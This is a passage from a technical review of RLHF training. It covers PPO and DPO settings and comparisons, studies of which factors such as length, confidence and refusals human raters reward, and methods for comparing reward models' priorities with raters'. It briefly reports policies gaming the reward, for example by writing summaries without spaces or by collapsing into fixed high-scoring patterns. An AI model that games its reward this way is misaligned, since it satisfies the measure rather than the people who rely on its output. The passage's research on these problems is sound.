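Huang and colleagues also used a KL coefficient of 0.05, but the penalty was not always large enough. In two runs with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, so the penalties were only about 2.5 and 4.25 points. The total reward was higher than in other runs, but the policies had started writing summaries with no spaces between words. GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy.

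The best β also depends on the reward model. Ivison and colleagues used 0.05 with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and 0.0325 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Lowering β further greatly reduced average performance with the smaller reward model but reduced it less with the larger one.

However, results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers, were best at the lowest β reported. The reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so a weaker penalty helped the policy produce answers that GPT-4 preferred. Math performance fell at the same time, which developers would have missed if they had tested only with AlpacaEval 2.

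### Scaling rewards and handling unfinished answers

Different reward models can produce scores with very different ranges. If developers normalize the scores before subtracting the KL penalty, a given β has a more consistent effect.

Zheng and colleagues recommend normalizing reward scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, then cutting off extreme values. In their tests, dividing by the standard deviation alone did not prevent training from going wrong. Ivison and colleagues did not normalize scores and found that PPO worked well with different score ranges.

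Huang and colleagues tested rescaling the rewards within each batch without changing the reward model. This made the policy's summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. When the researchers compared summaries of similar length, rescaling made little difference to GPT-3.5's preferences.

Developers also need a rule for answers that reach the length limit before they end. Huang and colleagues trained their reward model to score an answer only at the marker that ends it, so an answer without that marker has no meaningful score. They gave unfinished answers a fixed score of −1, while Ivison and colleagues used −10. This penalty teaches the policy to finish its answers, but it also adds a preference for shorter ones that comes from the developers rather than the raters' comparisons.

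### Starting the policy and value model

The value model often starts as a copy of the reward model. According to Huang and colleagues, this improves the first updates and reduces how far the policy drifts. But the reward model scores finished answers, while the value model has to assess unfinished ones. For one summary, their reward model gave −4.87 after the first token and 0.65 at the end. The low early scores were not valid, but a value model copied from this reward model would start by predicting them.

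Zheng and colleagues found that starting the value model from either the reward model or the supervised fine-tuned model gave similar results. Training was more stable when they trained the value model on its own before updating the policy.

The policy's starting point mattered much more. Applying PPO directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning first, severely damaged its language ability.

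### Mixing in pretraining data

Training for a high reward can weaken abilities that the reward model does not measure. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO lowered performance on public language benchmarks. To counter this, they added a term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to pretraining text. They called the combined method PPO-ptx.

Zheng and colleagues saw a similar decline on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese. Adding a loss term for pretraining data made the decline smaller. This term helps preserve general abilities, but it does not correct the factor weights in the reward model.

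### When to stop

A rising reward does not reliably show that the policy is improving. In Zheng and colleagues' early experiments, the reward rose and the training loss stabilized, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers to be better. KL divergence, answer length and perplexity (how unpredictable text is to a model) were more useful warning signs. When training collapsed, answers became longer and perplexity fell as the policy settled into fixed patterns that earned high scores.

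The best stopping point also depends on which ability developers care about. Ivison and colleagues trained a policy for three passes through the prompts using their 70-billion-parameter reward model. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, peaked halfway through the first pass. Its score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, peaked at the end of the first pass, while its AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving through all three. The researchers used one pass for their main experiments, partly because longer runs sometimes collapsed completely.

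Zheng and colleagues combined the settings that worked best for them into a version called PPO-max, which remained stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, human raters preferred the PPO-max policy's answer 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time. On prompts that tested helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%.

### How DPO avoids reinforcement learning

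The formula for the best possible policy also makes direct preference optimization possible. It expresses an answer's reward in terms of the policy, the reference policy and Z. When we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, Z cancels out. The Bradley–Terry model then gives:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B) / π_ref(B)))

Developers can therefore train the policy with the same kind of loss they would use for a reward model. They also don't need a value model or have to generate new answers from the policy during training.

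One drawback of this simplicity is that DPO can fit the comparisons without keeping the policy close to the reference policy. This is because multiplying the policy's probabilities for both answers by the same number does not change the formula's result, as Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*.

Huang and colleagues trained DPO policies and reward models on the same comparisons. The DPO policies generally became less likely to write even the answers raters had chosen. At all three model sizes, the rewards implied by the policies' probabilities also predicted new choices less accurately than the reward models did.

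### Comparing PPO and DPO on the same data

Ivison and colleagues compared the two methods using Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2. They trained policies on five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 comparisons from each. For PPO, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, then used the dataset's prompts for reinforcement learning. They tested the policies on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The starting model averaged 56.8.

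| Preference dataset | Source of preferences | DPO average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Website votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Volunteer users | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Human raters | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Synthetic data | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher in safety, but almost all of this difference came from Chatbot Arena, where DPO had made the model much less safe. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly worse for safety on average.

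These gains required more training time. PPO with 13-billion-parameter models took about three days on UltraFeedback, plus around ten hours to train the reward model, compared with nine hours for DPO.

Ivison and colleagues found that the choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. When they trained models with DPO on 14 datasets, the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. UltraFeedback scored highest when they chose the preferred answer by averaging separate ratings for different qualities, and 60.3 when they used a single overall rating.

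The best policies in the study therefore learned from GPT-4's preferences rather than human raters'. Their benchmark scores provide little evidence about whether they share human priorities.

The researchers also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Its average score was 64.1 with DPO, 64.9 with PPO and an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and 65.8 with PPO and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. One sentence in the paper puts DPO ahead of PPO, but the reported scores favor PPO.

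### Using larger reward models and more data

Ivison and colleagues also tested whether better reward models produce better policies. They trained reward models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of 259,851 comparisons.

UltraFeedback, Nectar, StackExchange and HH-RLHF each contributed 60,908 comparisons to the mixture. HelpSteer, an earlier Nvidia dataset with human ratings, added 9,270, and PRM800K, which pairs correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, added 6,949. Only about 30% of the mixture came from datasets labeled by people, not counting the website votes in StackExchange.

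The researchers evaluated each reward model on RewardBench and on how well it selected the best of 16 answers. They then used each reward model to train a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 answers | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
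| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average score. The 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model produced the best policy, but it beat the policy trained with the smaller UltraFeedback model by only 0.6 points, mostly because of math.

The choice of prompts may have hidden some of the differences between the reward models. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and all four reward models, even the weakest, had been trained on comparisons from that dataset. With prompts from the GSM8K training set instead, both larger reward models helped substantially. The best policy solved 62% of the test problems, up from 46% before PPO. The 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model, by contrast, did worse with prompts from outside UltraFeedback.

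Zheng and colleagues found a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness. After 200 training steps, their reward model was about as accurate as after a full pass through the data. But when they used the 200-step version for PPO, the results were unsatisfactory.

### PPO and its alternatives

Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey describes PPO as one of the most widely adopted methods for RLHF. This is a claim about the field as a whole, so we can't infer from it which algorithm was used to train any particular recent model. The survey also covers DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct.

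DPO was popular by 2024. Ivison and colleagues list Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the models trained with it, while Llama 2 Chat used PPO. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes DPO's main limitation as needing preference data. PPO can use any reward, including one from a program that checks math answers.

Other algorithms keep the reward but simplify the training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a value model. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. Omitting the value model saves memory, but GRPO requires more answers per prompt. Ivison and colleagues also mention good results from language-model versions of REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm.

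Replacing PPO with another algorithm does not by itself change whose priorities the policy learns. If developers use GRPO with a reward model trained on human comparisons, any errors in that model's factor weights still affect the policy.

Changing the source of the reward has a more direct effect. A program that checks math answers rewards correctness, regardless of which explanation people would prefer. With rubric rewards, a language model grades answers against a written list of criteria. The people who write the rubric choose its factors and sometimes their weights, so the priorities are stated rather than inferred from raters' choices.

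## Finding out which factors human raters reward

Researchers must know how raters weight factors before they can check whether a reward model weights them the same way. They choose a set of factors, measure each one in every answer, and estimate how much it affected the raters' choices. A mistake at any of these steps can lead researchers to attribute priorities to raters that they don't have, or to miss priorities that they do have.

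### Choosing the factors

Researchers can list factors in advance, as *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) did for the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released. Some of its 37 yes-or-no factors came from the raters' instructions, such as whether a summary served the same purpose as the original post. Others, such as whether the summary used many complex words, did not.

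*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) instead lists ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. The list is based on reasons that raters gave in earlier research and on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation.

A fixed list of factors is easy to interpret, but it can only reveal priorities that someone thought to include. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, WIMHF, that finds factors in the data. An embedding model first turns each answer in a pair into a long series of numbers that reflects its meaning. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's gives a numerical description of how the two differ.

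A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, with only about four active for a typical pair. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to correspond to one recognizable kind of difference.

The features are still unnamed, so GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. The researchers keep a feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. With 300 pairs, even a correlation of about 0.2 would pass, so a description can pass and still miss much of what the feature measures.

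The discovered features help predict raters' choices, achieving on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Some raters had explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

Neither approach can detect a preference for something that never varies. Participants in PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to talk to a chatbot about their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed in tone and in whether they engaged with the topic. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model prompted to write four answers with diverse values, so they differed more in content. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely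 to capture correctness. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how much raters value accuracy.

### Measuring a factor in a text

Simple rules work well for factors such as length, which a program can measure by counting words, but less well for qualities that depend on meaning. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the number of numbers and capitalized words per 100 words to estimate how factual and informative an answer was. An answer full of wrong dates would score highly on this measure. When the measure rose by one standard deviation, readers' ratings of the same quality rose by only 0.01 standard deviations.

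Learned metrics can go beyond individual words, but they may measure only something close to the intended factor. Chen and colleagues measured helpfulness as the similarity between each answer and its prompt, calculated from a language model's embeddings. An answer that just repeats the question would score well. This similarity was almost unrelated to what readers perceived, again with an association of 0.01.

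Language models can judge qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as whether a summary keeps the purpose of the original. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 split each summary into individual facts and check them against the source. The researchers checked 50 summaries by hand and found that GPT-4 had extracted the facts correctly from 86% of them. It was 89% accurate at spotting invented facts and 83% accurate at judging whether a fact was relevant to the main point. Informal writing caused many of the extraction errors. For instance, GPT-4 found no fact in "What do?", which a Reddit user had written to ask for advice.

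Researchers sometimes check a language model's judgments by running it again. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 score chatbot conversations for four traits, and separate runs agreed closely, with correlations above 0.88. This shows only that the scores are repeatable, because a model can make the same errors in each run.

Human raters also make errors when they judge individual factors. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some questions paired with answers to other questions. These answers were irrelevant, but no more likely to contradict themselves or get facts wrong. Raters still marked them down for both. They seem to have decided that the answers were bad and then found more faults in them.

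### Factor scores

Once each answer has a measurement for each factor, researchers can count how often raters chose the answer with more of it. A factor score turns this count into a number from −1 to 1, which makes it useful for factor-level comparisons such as those of Oh and colleagues. A pair is concordant for a factor if the preferred answer has more of it, discordant if the preferred answer has less, and tied if both have the same amount:

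factor score = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant + tied)

Suppose raters judge 100 pairs of answers. The preferred answer is longer in 60 pairs and shorter in 30, and the two answers are equally long in 10. The factor score for length is (60 − 30) / 100 = 0.30.

A score of 1 means that raters always chose the longer answer, and −1 that they always chose the shorter one. The score uses only the direction of each difference, so an answer one word longer counts as much as one 500 words longer. This makes it easy to compare factors measured in different units.

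Ties can give a low score to a factor that matters a great deal but rarely differs between the two answers. If one answer contains a dangerous mistake in 10 of 100 pairs, and raters reject that answer every time, avoiding dangerous mistakes gets a factor score of only 0.10. That is a third of the score for length in the previous example.

### Factor scores and regression weights

A factor score also doesn't account for anything else that differs between the answers, so a factor can have a high score just because it often accompanies one that raters care about. In an invented example, raters choose the answer with more facts 90% of the time and ignore length, but the answer with more facts is also longer in 80 of 100 pairs.

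| Pairs | Number | Chose more facts | Chose longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with more facts is longer | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Answer with more facts is shorter | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| All pairs | 100 | 90 | 74 |

The factor score is 0.80 for facts and 0.48 for length. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that raters care about both.

Regression estimates how much each factor contributes while holding the other measured factors fixed. For choices between two answers, a logistic regression looks like this:

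log-odds of choosing A = (facts weight × facts difference) + (length weight × length difference)

If each difference is 1 when A has more of the factor and −1 when B does, the facts weight is 2.20 and the length weight is 0. The regression separates the two factors because raters chose the answer with more facts 90% of the time, whether it was longer or shorter.

This works only if the regression includes the factor that raters care about. If it left out the number of facts, it would give length a weight of 1.05.

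Measuring the facts badly causes a similar problem. Suppose the measure picks the wrong answer as having more facts in a random 20% of pairs. In a large sample with the same proportions, the regression would give facts and length equal weights of 0.88. The longer answer also has more facts in 80% of pairs, so length is as good a clue as the measure of facts. An error rate of 20% is only slightly worse than the rate Hu and colleagues found when GPT-4 judged relevance.

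Other methods can capture effects that depend on combinations of factors. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) predicts human preferences from twelve attributes with a collection of decision trees, then uses a method called SHAP to divide each prediction among the attributes. But this division still describes what helps predict the choices, and it has the same problem with attributes that researchers left out or measured badly.

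### What readers reward in summaries

Hu and colleagues analyzed 5,000 of the Reddit comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' project. When a rater preferred one summary, they counted a win for each of its factors over each of the other summary's factors, leaving out any factors the two summaries shared. They then used a version of the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each factor's strength from its wins and losses.

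| Factor | Strength |
|---|---|
| Has the same purpose as the post | 0.0742 |
| Is clear and unambiguous | 0.0591 |
| Matches the style of the post | 0.0499 |
| Is fluent | 0.0428 |
| Contains no invented facts | 0.0377 |
| Is in the longest quarter of summaries | 0.0335 |
| Is in the shortest quarter of summaries | 0.0139 |
| Contains many off-topic facts | 0.0100 |
| Contains many invented facts | 0.0067 |

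The estimated chance that one factor beats another is its strength divided by the sum of their two strengths. By this estimate, having the same purpose as the post beats having no invented facts about 66% of the time.

The raters' instructions put accuracy above purpose, and style last. In the rankings, purpose came first, style third, and having no invented facts seventh. Raters may have given accuracy less weight than Stiennon and colleagues intended. But they strongly disliked summaries with many invented facts, so accuracy may have mattered mainly when a summary was very inaccurate.

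It is hard to conclude more than this from the sports-league method, because every factor of a preferred summary gets credit for the win, including those that had nothing to do with it. Hu and colleagues found that summaries with good style and matching purpose also tended to have fewer invented facts. The strengths therefore resemble factor scores more than regression weights. The method at least filters out pure noise, since random factors that the researchers added did not rank among the strongest or weakest.

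Raters also rewarded different factors for news articles than for Reddit posts. For news, they preferred longer summaries that covered more of the source, while off-topic facts made little difference, probably because the summaries contained few of them. For Reddit posts, raters disliked very short summaries but had less of a preference for very long ones.

### Errors that raters miss

A low weight for accuracy can mean that raters don't care about mistakes, or that they don't notice them. A study by Hosking and colleagues helps separate these explanations.

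The researchers first collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them from four language models. One group of raters marked which of the ten kinds of error each text contained, and a different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. They then used Lasso, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero, to see which errors lowered the overall score.

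Refusing to answer lowered raters' scores most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered them much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had a weight of zero, but each appeared in less than 1% of the texts. The zero weight therefore does not show that raters would tolerate harmful content.

Raters agreed with each other far more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64). Checking a fact takes more work than noticing that a model has refused to answer.

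The researchers then varied how confident the texts sounded by giving the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. They collected ratings for 1,500 new texts. They also carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

The paid raters missed factual errors, especially in confident texts. They thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without special instructions, but the researchers' checks found fewer. The cautious texts were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

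This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the tone deliberately. But the instructions also changed other things. For example, cautious instructions raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers had to leave the refusals out of the comparison.

Confidence also correlated with overall scores, at 0.68. The reason is harder to identify, since good answers may simply sound more confident. If raters treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, they will favor confident answers even if accuracy is all they want. A reward model trained on their choices would then learn to reward confident answers, including wrong ones.

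### How tastes differ between datasets

The factors that people reward also depend on who they are, what they ask and which answers they see. Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven preference datasets and estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding fixed the difference in length between the two answers.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
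|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or avoids a direct answer | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Gives definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
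| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Raters across the datasets tended to favor direct, relevant answers and answers with lists and headings. Other preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena users often preferred a harmful answer to a refusal, so Movva and colleagues tried relabeling some of these comparisons.

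*VibeCheck* (2024), which also looks for factors automatically, found similar tastes on Chatbot Arena. When users compared Llama 3 with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, they tended to favor humor, visual formatting and less emphasis on ethics. Their priorities also varied with the task. For instance, logical rigor had little effect on preferences for writing tasks.

Developers often combine such datasets to train one reward model, as Ivison and colleagues did. The resulting model has no single group of raters whose priorities it could match, so researchers need to compare it with each dataset's raters separately or decide how much each group should count.

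The sustainability result also shows that a feature's weight is easy to misinterpret. Raters seem to dislike answers about sustainability, which is surprising because 75% of them described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. When the researchers read the comparisons, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The raters were probably penalizing irrelevance, which the regression did not include as a feature. A reward model that learned to penalize sustainability itself would make mistakes on questions where the topic is relevant.

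### What people say and what they reward

The studies so far infer priorities from choices or ratings. PRISM also asked people what mattered to them before they talked to any chatbot, so Chen and colleagues could compare these stated priorities with the ones inferred from ratings. Their working paper covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 rated responses.

Participants first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety on a scale from 0 to 100. They then held up to seven conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants rated how well their preferred answer did on seven qualities and how much each quality had influenced their choice.

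Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were meant to capture the qualities in the survey. For example, similarity to the prompt was used as a measure of helpfulness. The survey had not mentioned the other five, which included length. The researchers then used regression to compare answers to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

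| Feature | Change in rating per standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | 0.31 |
| Similarity to the prompt | +3.69 | 0.19 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 | 0.20 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | 0.19 |
| Coherence | +1.58 | 0.22 |
| Cautious phrases | +0.05 | 0.16 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, even though the models in PRISM had instructions to write fewer than 50 words. Participants also considered longer answers more factual and thought they covered more viewpoints, so length probably did not matter only for its own sake. The text measures of these qualities were poor, so the length weight may include some of their effect. This weight was also 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects.

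The researchers next tested whether people who said a quality mattered more also gave it more weight in their ratings. They adjusted each person's importance ratings for that person's average and spread to show which qualities mattered most to that person relative to the other qualities.

On average, these stated priorities were not clearly related to the weights on the text measures. When a quality's stated importance rose by one standard deviation, the weight on its text measure rose by only 0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08. This doesn't necessarily mean that people don't know what they want.

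But the result changed when Chen and colleagues measured the qualities from other participants' opinions of each model instead of from its text. If these participants found a model's answers creative, for example, that model got a high creativity score. With these scores, the weight rose by 0.85 points for each standard deviation of stated importance, with a standard error of 0.23. People who said they valued creativity did tend to give higher ratings to models that others found creative.

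General quality could explain part of this, since models that people considered good in one respect usually did well in the others. The average correlation between the seven scores was 0.92. But when the researchers removed what the scores had in common, a smaller relationship of 0.29 remained. Matching each priority with the wrong quality made the relationship disappear.

The near-zero result for the text measures is weak evidence that people lack insight into their own priorities, because most of these measures barely tracked what readers perceived. The opinion-based scores may also have done better partly because averaging many people's judgments reduces noise. Chen and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations, and they added much of this comparison after writing their original analysis plan.

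Some participants had asked for shorter or longer answers in written feedback. These specific requests predicted how much weight they gave length, but their stated priorities among the seven survey qualities did not. Participants who asked for shorter answers more often in other conversations gave length less weight, even when the researchers counted only earlier conversations.

The reasons people gave for individual choices also matched how they perceived the answers better than they matched the text itself. Someone who said they chose an answer for its creativity usually rated it as creative, but this reason had little to do with any feature of the text that the researchers measured. A sincere reason can still fail to reveal that length or formatting made the answer seem better.

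### Differences between individuals

Some of the variation in PRISM reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for the spread of each person's ratings, Chen and colleagues estimated an average length weight of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, all else being equal.

Identifying these people is much harder. The researchers split each participant's conversations into two halves and estimated the participant's feature weights separately from each half. The two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.021. A typical participant had only six conversations, and simulations showed that this was too few to recover differences of the estimated size.

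Information about individuals also barely helped predict their choices. A model that ignored personal differences put two answers in the right order 65.8% of the time. The most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model without any personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

More ratings per person can help identify individual raters' preferences. In the Community Alignment data, raters generally disliked paragraphs and preferred bulleted lists, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning this preference from up to 16 of a rater's conversations made predictions of their other choices slightly but significantly more accurate.

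Kirk and colleagues tested whether tailoring a model to personal preferences made a difference to the people using it. They invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk to four versions of Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which. One was the standard model, and another had a description of the participant in its prompt. The researchers had trained the other two with DPO on the PRISM ratings. One of these learned from everyone's pooled preferences, and the other also learned a representation of each individual.

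Participants rated the version trained on pooled preferences 4.33 points higher than the standard model on a 100-point scale, and the individually trained version 5.78 points higher. Most of the improvement therefore came from preferences that people shared, at least with the amount of individual data PRISM contained.

Participants in this experiment also preferred longer answers. In the opening turn, each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that they would choose an answer by 1.57. They rewarded specificity as well, which GPT-5.4 scored on a ten-point scale. With length held fixed, conversation ratings were 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity, a larger effect than for sycophancy or friendliness.

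Kirk and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a substitute for the participants. They gave it each person's demographic details and written preferences, then showed it that person's conversations. It reproduced the overall popularity of the four models almost perfectly, but identified a participant's favorite model only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Simulated raters may be adequate for estimating broad preferences, but they are a poor way to find out how individuals differ.

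### Which priorities a reward model should match

When what people say differs from what they reward, researchers have to decide which one to compare with a reward model.

There are good reasons to use revealed priorities. A reward model learns only from choices, so survey answers it was not trained on are an unfair test of how well it learned. Choices also show how people trade one quality against another. PRISM participants gave average importance ratings of 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factuality and 86.8 for fluency, but these ratings show almost nothing about which quality they would give up to have more of another. People may also not think to mention features such as length and formatting, even when these affect their choices.

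However, revealed priorities could depend on whether researchers infer them from ratings, rankings or engagement. Participants in PRISM-X rated and ranked the same four conversations, but the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time. The model they messaged first, or wrote to most, was their stated favorite even less often, about 30% to 39% of the time.

Choices can also reflect mistakes that raters would want to correct. A rater who chooses a confident but false answer because they trust it probably wouldn't defend that choice after checking the facts. This is the main argument for stated priorities, which describe what people want when a particular answer isn't misleading them. Stated priorities also seem fairly stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the preferences they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still applied.

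But stated priorities can be too vague to train a model. Someone who asks for factual answers has not said how many extra words a fact is worth, or whether they prefer a confident guess or an admission of uncertainty. Developers would have to decide these things for them.

To test whether a reward model has learned accurately from its raters, researchers should compare it with the raters' revealed priorities, using the same pairs, factors and measurements for both. If raters give confidence too much weight and the reward model does the same, it has measured their behavior correctly.

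That doesn't make it a good target for training. For factors that people often misjudge, such as accuracy, the choices they make after checking the answers properly would be a better standard. Hosking and colleagues' careful checks provide such a standard for factual errors, and Wang and colleagues moved closer to it by requiring raters to search the internet when they were unsure. Choices made after checking are still revealed preferences, but they are better informed.

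## Comparing a reward model's factor priorities with those of raters

Researchers can analyze a reward model's choices much as they analyze a person's. They have the model score the pairs of answers that raters judged, treat the higher-scoring answer in each pair as its choice, and identify which factors correlate with being chosen. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), a study of how people and models judge computer code, applies this method to reward models.

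If the reward model and the raters judge the same pairs and the researchers measure the factors only once, measurement errors affect both sides. This makes the comparison fairer than one between separate studies, but it doesn't solve the problem that factors vary together.

### How PROFILE compares two rankings

Oh and colleagues applied their method, PROFILE, to three sets of human judgments: ratings of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project, scores for answers on a Reddit forum about academic life, and comparisons of answers that a model wrote using web documents. They left out pairs that people rated as ties.

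Ten of the thirteen factors apply to summaries. One is intent alignment, which means that the summary has the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice. Another is formality alignment, which means that the summary is about as formal as the post.

A program measured length and the share of a summary's words that did not appear in the post. A learned metric called UniEval rated fluency and coherence, and GPT-4o measured the other nine factors. When the researchers checked 50 examples, GPT-4o was right about intent in 86% and about formality in 92%. In most of its errors, it marked a summary as mismatched because the content was inaccurate, even though the intent or formality was fine. The scores for these two factors may therefore partly reflect the raters' dislike of inaccurate content.

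The paper also prints the same GPT-4o prompt for intent alignment as for staying on topic. This looks like a copying error, but readers can't check exactly how the researchers measured the factor that mattered most.

PROFILE calculates a factor score for every factor and judge, then ranks each judge's factors from the highest score to the lowest. It compares two rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of factors and asks whether both judges put the same one first:

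tau = (pairs of factors in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs of factors

Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The ten factors for summaries make 45 pairs. The ranking based on GPT-4o's judgments of summaries matched people's order in 41 pairs and reversed it in 4, so tau was (41 − 4) / 45, or 0.822. In those four pairs, GPT-4o ranked formality above intent, length above both the number of facts and coverage of the post, and fluency above invented facts.

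PROFILE ranks factors by their signed scores, so an important factor can come last if people strongly dislike it. In the answers based on web documents, invented facts scored −0.139 and ranked tenth out of ten, but only one factor, whether the answer addressed the question, had a score further from zero.

### What people, judges and writers rank first

When the eight language models in the study compared two existing answers, they could also rate them as tied. In a separate writing task, each model produced five answers to each prompt, one for each score from 1 to 5. Of any two of these answers, PROFILE treats the one with the higher intended score as the one the model prefers.

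Two of the models are policies that Ivison and colleagues trained with PPO as part of their Tulu 2.5 series. Both policies have 13 billion parameters, but one was trained with a reward model of 13 billion parameters and the other with a reward model of 70 billion.

The table gives the factor scores for summaries.

| Factor | People | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-4o as writer | Tulu 2.5 (13B reward model) as judge |
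|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | 0.596 | 0.626 | 0.142 | 0.102 |
| Formality alignment | 0.594 | 0.770 | 0.169 | 0.081 |
| Number of facts | 0.328 | 0.362 | 0.844 | 0.039 |
| Coverage of the post | 0.274 | 0.339 | 0.779 | 0.069 |
| Length | 0.257 | 0.386 | 0.976 | 0.048 |
| Coherence | 0.180 | 0.258 | 0.492 | 0.114 |
| Off-topic facts | 0.050 | −0.005 | −0.034 | −0.053 |
| Invented facts | −0.037 | −0.106 | 0.058 | −0.076 |
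| Fluency | −0.072 | −0.033 | −0.012 | 0.016 |
| New words | −0.167 | −0.213 | 0.508 | −0.029 |

Intent and formality were the top factors both for people and for GPT-4o as a judge. When GPT-4o wrote summaries, length was the top factor, and its higher-scoring summaries also used more words that weren't in the post, which people tended to dislike.

One Reddit user discovered an unpaid $500 gas bill from a college house. GPT-4o's summary for a score of 5 had 93 words and mentioned that the user was new to Reddit and had moved back to the Midwest. People preferred its summary for a score of 3, which had 61 words and left these details out.

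The next table shows how closely each model's ranking of factors matched people's. Pairwise agreement is the share of summary pairs on which the model, as a judge, chose the same summary as people did.

| Model | Tau as judge | Tau as writer | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.822 | 0.156 | 78.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.778 | 0.289 | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.733 | 0.111 | 70.5% |
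| Tulu 2.5 (70B reward model) | 0.644 | 0.111 | 52.0% |
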